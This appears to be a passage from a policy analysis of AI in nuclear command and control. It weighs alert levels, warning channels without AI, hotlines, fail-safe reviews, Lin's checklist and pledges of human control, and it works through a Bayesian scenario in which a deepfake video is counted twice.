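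Critics of the rule say it would make a first strike more attractive, because an attacker could count on catching the missiles in their silos. But an attacker of the United States would still face around 1,000 warheads at sea. Ensuring that someone survives to give the order is a harder problem. Britain's prime minister writes a sealed letter to each submarine's commander with instructions in case the government is destroyed. This makes retaliation possible after an attack on the capital, but it could leave the decision to an officer who knows very little about what has happened.

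A state could also scrap its silo missiles, leaving none that it might have to launch in a hurry. Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that this would reduce the danger from false warnings, but he takes no position on whether the United States should do it. Defenders of the silos reply that an attacker would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them. Without them, the United States would depend much more on its submarines staying hidden, and Lin's examples of nuclear risk include an adversary using AI and better sensors to find submarines.

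Governments could also agree on limits that would give everyone more warning. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests bans on anti-satellite weapons, submarine-launched missiles on depressed trajectories and weapons that strike the ground from space. He thinks having more time to decide may reduce the pressure to use AI. Other countries can observe missile tests, so a ban on testing depressed trajectories would be much easier to verify than a limit on software. But military planners would object to losing these options.

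### A warning channel without AI

A state could keep one path from its sensors to its leader free of machine learning. Crews would read satellite and radar data with rule-based software and report separately from any AI system. The leader could compare the two reports, which would help with trust. Without such a channel, Lin writes, an automated chain might start with raw sensor data and end with a confident recommendation to the leader, who would still decide but would have no other information.

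Lin also argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 false alarm for a real attack. He thinks only knowledge from outside the command system could have revealed the error. But he assumes the false data imitated every sensor, whereas the satellites' raw data showed no launches. A channel without AI would keep that raw data available as a check.

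The second channel would need its own crews and maintenance for decades, and leaders would need a rule for when the two channels disagree. If each channel detects 99% of attacks and their errors are independent, acting only when both raise an alarm increases the share of missed attacks from 1% to about 2%. If one alarm is enough, leaders have to deal with false alarms from both channels. A state whose forces can survive an attack can accept the extra missed attacks because it can retaliate later, but a state with vulnerable forces might not.

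Both channels would also use the same satellites and radars, so the second would protect against errors in interpreting the data but not against errors in the data itself, such as a false satellite detection caused by sunlight. No nuclear-armed state has publicly promised to maintain a second channel.

### Hotlines and launch notices

Leaders can use a hotline to ask what an adversary is doing and to confirm who is speaking. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 because messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Their hotline carries text, not voice, so a cloned voice would be useless on it. India and Pakistan also have direct lines and notify each other before testing ballistic missiles.

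A hotline is more useful for claims the other side can check than for simple denials. If Moscow explains that a fuel store is burning near one of its missile fields, American analysts can look for the fire. A denial alone should hardly change anyone's estimate, because a leader planning a surprise attack would deny it just as an innocent one would. Authentication can confirm who sent the denial but not whether it is true.

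A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Blair's timetable leaves no time for a call once missiles are flying, so leaders would benefit most from a hotline if they started using it days earlier.

Advance notice of launches takes much less time, but it has to reach the right people. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in 1995, but the notice didn't reach the radar crews. A government could easily test this by sending a practice notice and asking the crews on duty whether they received it.

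### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. These reviews can protect all five conditions, because reviewers can examine everything that influences a leader's decision. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of reviews in every nuclear-armed state, this time covering AI.

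It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A review team would need experts in both AI and nuclear operations, because the people who build the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

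It would also have many systems to examine. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. He wants officials to identify how AI in those networks could influence nuclear decisions, and to give senior leaders the results before a crisis, when there may be no time to ask.

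Governments will be reluctant to show outside reviewers their most secret systems, and a review could be out of date after the next software update. Requiring a new review for every major change would help but also delay useful repairs. Shanahan adds that no current simulation can capture how the whole nuclear command system would behave in a real crisis. A review can still find simpler problems, such as two supposedly independent reports that come from the same model.

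He also proposes a less demanding safeguard, that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A similar rule for ordinary intelligence reports might have stopped the operation against the Chinese ship, because the commanders didn't know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. But if nearly every report carries an AI label, officers will stop noticing it. The label would be more useful if it listed the original evidence and showed which conclusions came from the software.

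### Lin's five principles

In 2025 Lin offered five principles for using AI in the "nuclear enterprise", by which he means the weapons, the missiles and aircraft that deliver them, and the command system:

- Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command.
- AI's risks depend on a state's whole nuclear posture, including whether its forces could survive an attack.
- States are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces, because they couldn't verify them.
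- Each state can still reduce the risks from its own AI.
- AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by flagging warning signs about people with access to nuclear weapons so that officials can investigate.

Lin's most practical advice is on how a state can reduce its own risks. He suggests asking six questions about any proposed use of AI, and the use is less risky for each question answered "yes". He has also provisionally answered the questions for five functions of nuclear command.

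| Question | Managing forces | Monitoring the situation | Planning | Deciding | Carrying out decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the stakes fairly low? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Is business doing something similar? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
| Do humans have time to review the output? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can people check the output against facts? | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
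| Can the rest of the system work without the AI? | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Are there ways to limit the worst failures? | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |

Based on these answers, AI is most suitable for managing forces, which includes predicting when parts will fail, and least suitable for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Lin says that the checklist should start a discussion rather than settle it, and that the questions have no common scale. One "no" about the stakes could matter more than several "yes" answers elsewhere.

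His answer about time for monitoring is too optimistic for a missile alarm. Analysts following an adversary's forces usually have hours to review the software's output, but in Blair's timetable the warning teams have about three minutes. Governments should therefore answer the questions separately for an ordinary day and for an attack warning.

Lin is pessimistic about international limits because they are hard to verify. Satellites could detect missile silos and submarines under construction, but they can't detect what software a computer is running. Inspectors would have to examine the running code, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. This is a good reason not to rely on a rival's promises, but promises can still matter because officers and legislators can hold their own government to them.

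### Practising with false information

Leaders and their advisers could rehearse crises in which some of the information is false. An exercise might include a deepfake, a mistaken AI summary and a real but surprising intelligence report. This would mainly help participants calibrate their trust in information. It would also give officials practice with the launch process, which most of the people likely to advise a president had barely seen when Chambers and colleagues studied it.

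Tao's experiment suggests that people can become more cautious about an AI adviser's advice after seeing it make even one mistake. But general warnings about deepfakes can lead people to reject genuine material, so an exercise should include true reports that look false. If ten of twenty reports are fake, a leader who rejects all twenty will catch every fake but miss every real warning. It would be better to ask leaders how likely each report is to be true and show them afterwards how often they were right.

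Heads of government have little time for exercises and may not want subordinates to watch them make mistakes. Private sessions would avoid the embarrassment but exclude the advisers who need to learn how their leader handles doubt. Realistic false data is also dangerous if it reaches the live warning system, as the simulated attack did in 1979, so exercises need equipment with no connection to that system.

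### Promises to keep humans in control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in a non-binding statement the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had already made a broader promise in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. "Informing" could cover warning and intelligence, which the statement with Xi doesn't mention.

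Britain has promised that humans will keep political control of its nuclear weapons, whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems. In a 2022 paper, Britain, France and the United States promised human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. Shanahan notes that the paper doesn't mention AI. He also found that the State Department had included similar language in a draft declaration on military AI, but that the final version didn't mention nuclear weapons.

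Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's main passage. The legal database ETO AGORA gives the section's title as a "sense of Congress", which usually expresses an opinion and creates no enforceable duty.

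Section 1638 also allows many uses of AI. It permits AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping human judgement over nuclear use, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission, according to Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This is compatible with section 1638 because he was describing their use to analyse and interpret data.

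India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India also called for lower alert levels and offered to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment. Lower alert levels would do more to give leaders time to decide than a promise about AI, because they would make a hasty launch physically harder.

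The nuclear-armed states have been much less willing to accept international rules. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of these systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies for putting that into practice. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

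Mennesson and Harjani (2026) found in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan were not among the opponents. The resolution quotes promises by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none of the four voted for it. One possible reason is that it covers the whole command system, while the promise by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use the weapons. The United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that it warned of a "global governance regime" for the technology.

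Proposals for human control also came up at the May 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where they at first had unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). An early draft called for "full and effective" human control at all times. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the draft of 21 May replaced this with a general reference to discussing new technologies. That draft also dropped calls for the lowest feasible alert levels and for agreements to exchange data and notifications, and instead asked the nuclear powers to "explore voluntary measures". InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts.

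The conference ended the next day without an agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute this largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over wording about Iran's nuclear programme, so AI wasn't the main obstacle.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*, 2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference.

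### Why human control is not enough

A government could keep all these promises and still leave its leader with a few minutes to decide, mistaken evidence and no reason to trust it. Humans were in control when they approved the strike on the school in Minab and when they sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship, but they were acting on false information both times. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also questions how meaningful human control can be if people have to decide so fast that they need AI to keep up.

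Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they raise the question of what the human does. Governments still disagree about the answer. A more specific promise would be useful. For example, it could guarantee that the leader sees at least one assessment made without AI, knows which other assessments used it, and never has to decide before a second type of sensor has had time to confirm an attack. Officials could test whether their own system met these standards, although a rival might have no way to check.

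Promises about nuclear decisions also do not cover conventional weapons that could start a nuclear crisis. Lin points out that no state has promised to keep a human in the loop for attacks on satellites. In 2008, an American warship destroyed a satellite with a missile-defence interceptor, after engineers had changed its software and added instruments. The contractor Lockheed Martin is now adding AI to the Aegis system that fires such interceptors. If Aegis launched one to stop a ballistic missile, China might think the target was a satellite.

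### A video and a heat source

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in the second week of a conventional war. A video spreads online in which the enemy's president announces a nuclear strike. Minutes later, a satellite detects a heat source in an enemy missile field that might be a launch. AI software combines the satellite data with news and intelligence reports and gives the leader a single probability of attack.

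Before the heat source and the video appeared, the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000. The heat source is 100 times as likely to appear if there is an attack as if there isn't, and the software assumes the same of the video. Combining the two, it reports a 91% chance of attack. The leader has also seen the video and, not knowing that the software has already counted it, counts it again. This raises the leader's estimate to 99.9%.

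| What the leader does | Estimated chance of attack | Secure forces (99% threshold) | Vulnerable forces (80% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the video twice | 99.9% | Launch | Launch |
| Counts the video once | 91% | Wait | Launch |
| Also allows for how common such fakes are | 17% | Wait | Wait |
| Also learns that radar shows no missile | 0.2% | Wait | Wait |

A label on the software's estimate, or a fail-safe review that had found the problem earlier, would stop the leader from counting the video twice. That would change the decision for the state with secure forces, but not for the one with vulnerable forces.

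A leader with training might then ask how many similar videos have appeared that week. If staff have already found dozens of fakes, the video might be only twice as likely to appear during an attack as at any other time. That would lower the estimate to 17%, and neither state should launch.

The radar report comes through a channel without AI, so the software's interpretation of the satellite data can't have influenced it. If the radar would miss only 1 in 100 real attacks, its failure to detect anything divides the odds of an attack by about 100. But the leader has to wait until a missile would have risen above the radar's horizon. The radar report also wouldn't be enough by itself for the state with vulnerable forces. If that state's leader still believed the video and counted it twice, the estimated probability of an attack would fall only from 99.9% to 91%.

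The enemy's president might say over the hotline that the video is fake, but a leader planning a surprise attack might say the same. If the president adds that a fuel store is burning beside the missile field, satellite pictures could confirm the fire, which could explain the heat source.

A promise of human control would not change any decision in the table, because a human already makes the decision in every row. A rule against launching on warning would change both launches in the first row, and the remaining one in the second, to waiting, even if every other measure failed. The drawback is that the state would also wait when an attack was real. In the largest attack that Montoya and Kemp simulated, the United States would then lose most of its silo missiles but still have its submarines at sea. A state that kept its whole arsenal in a few known places could lose all of it, so it would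 have to spread out or hide its weapons before it could safely adopt the rule.
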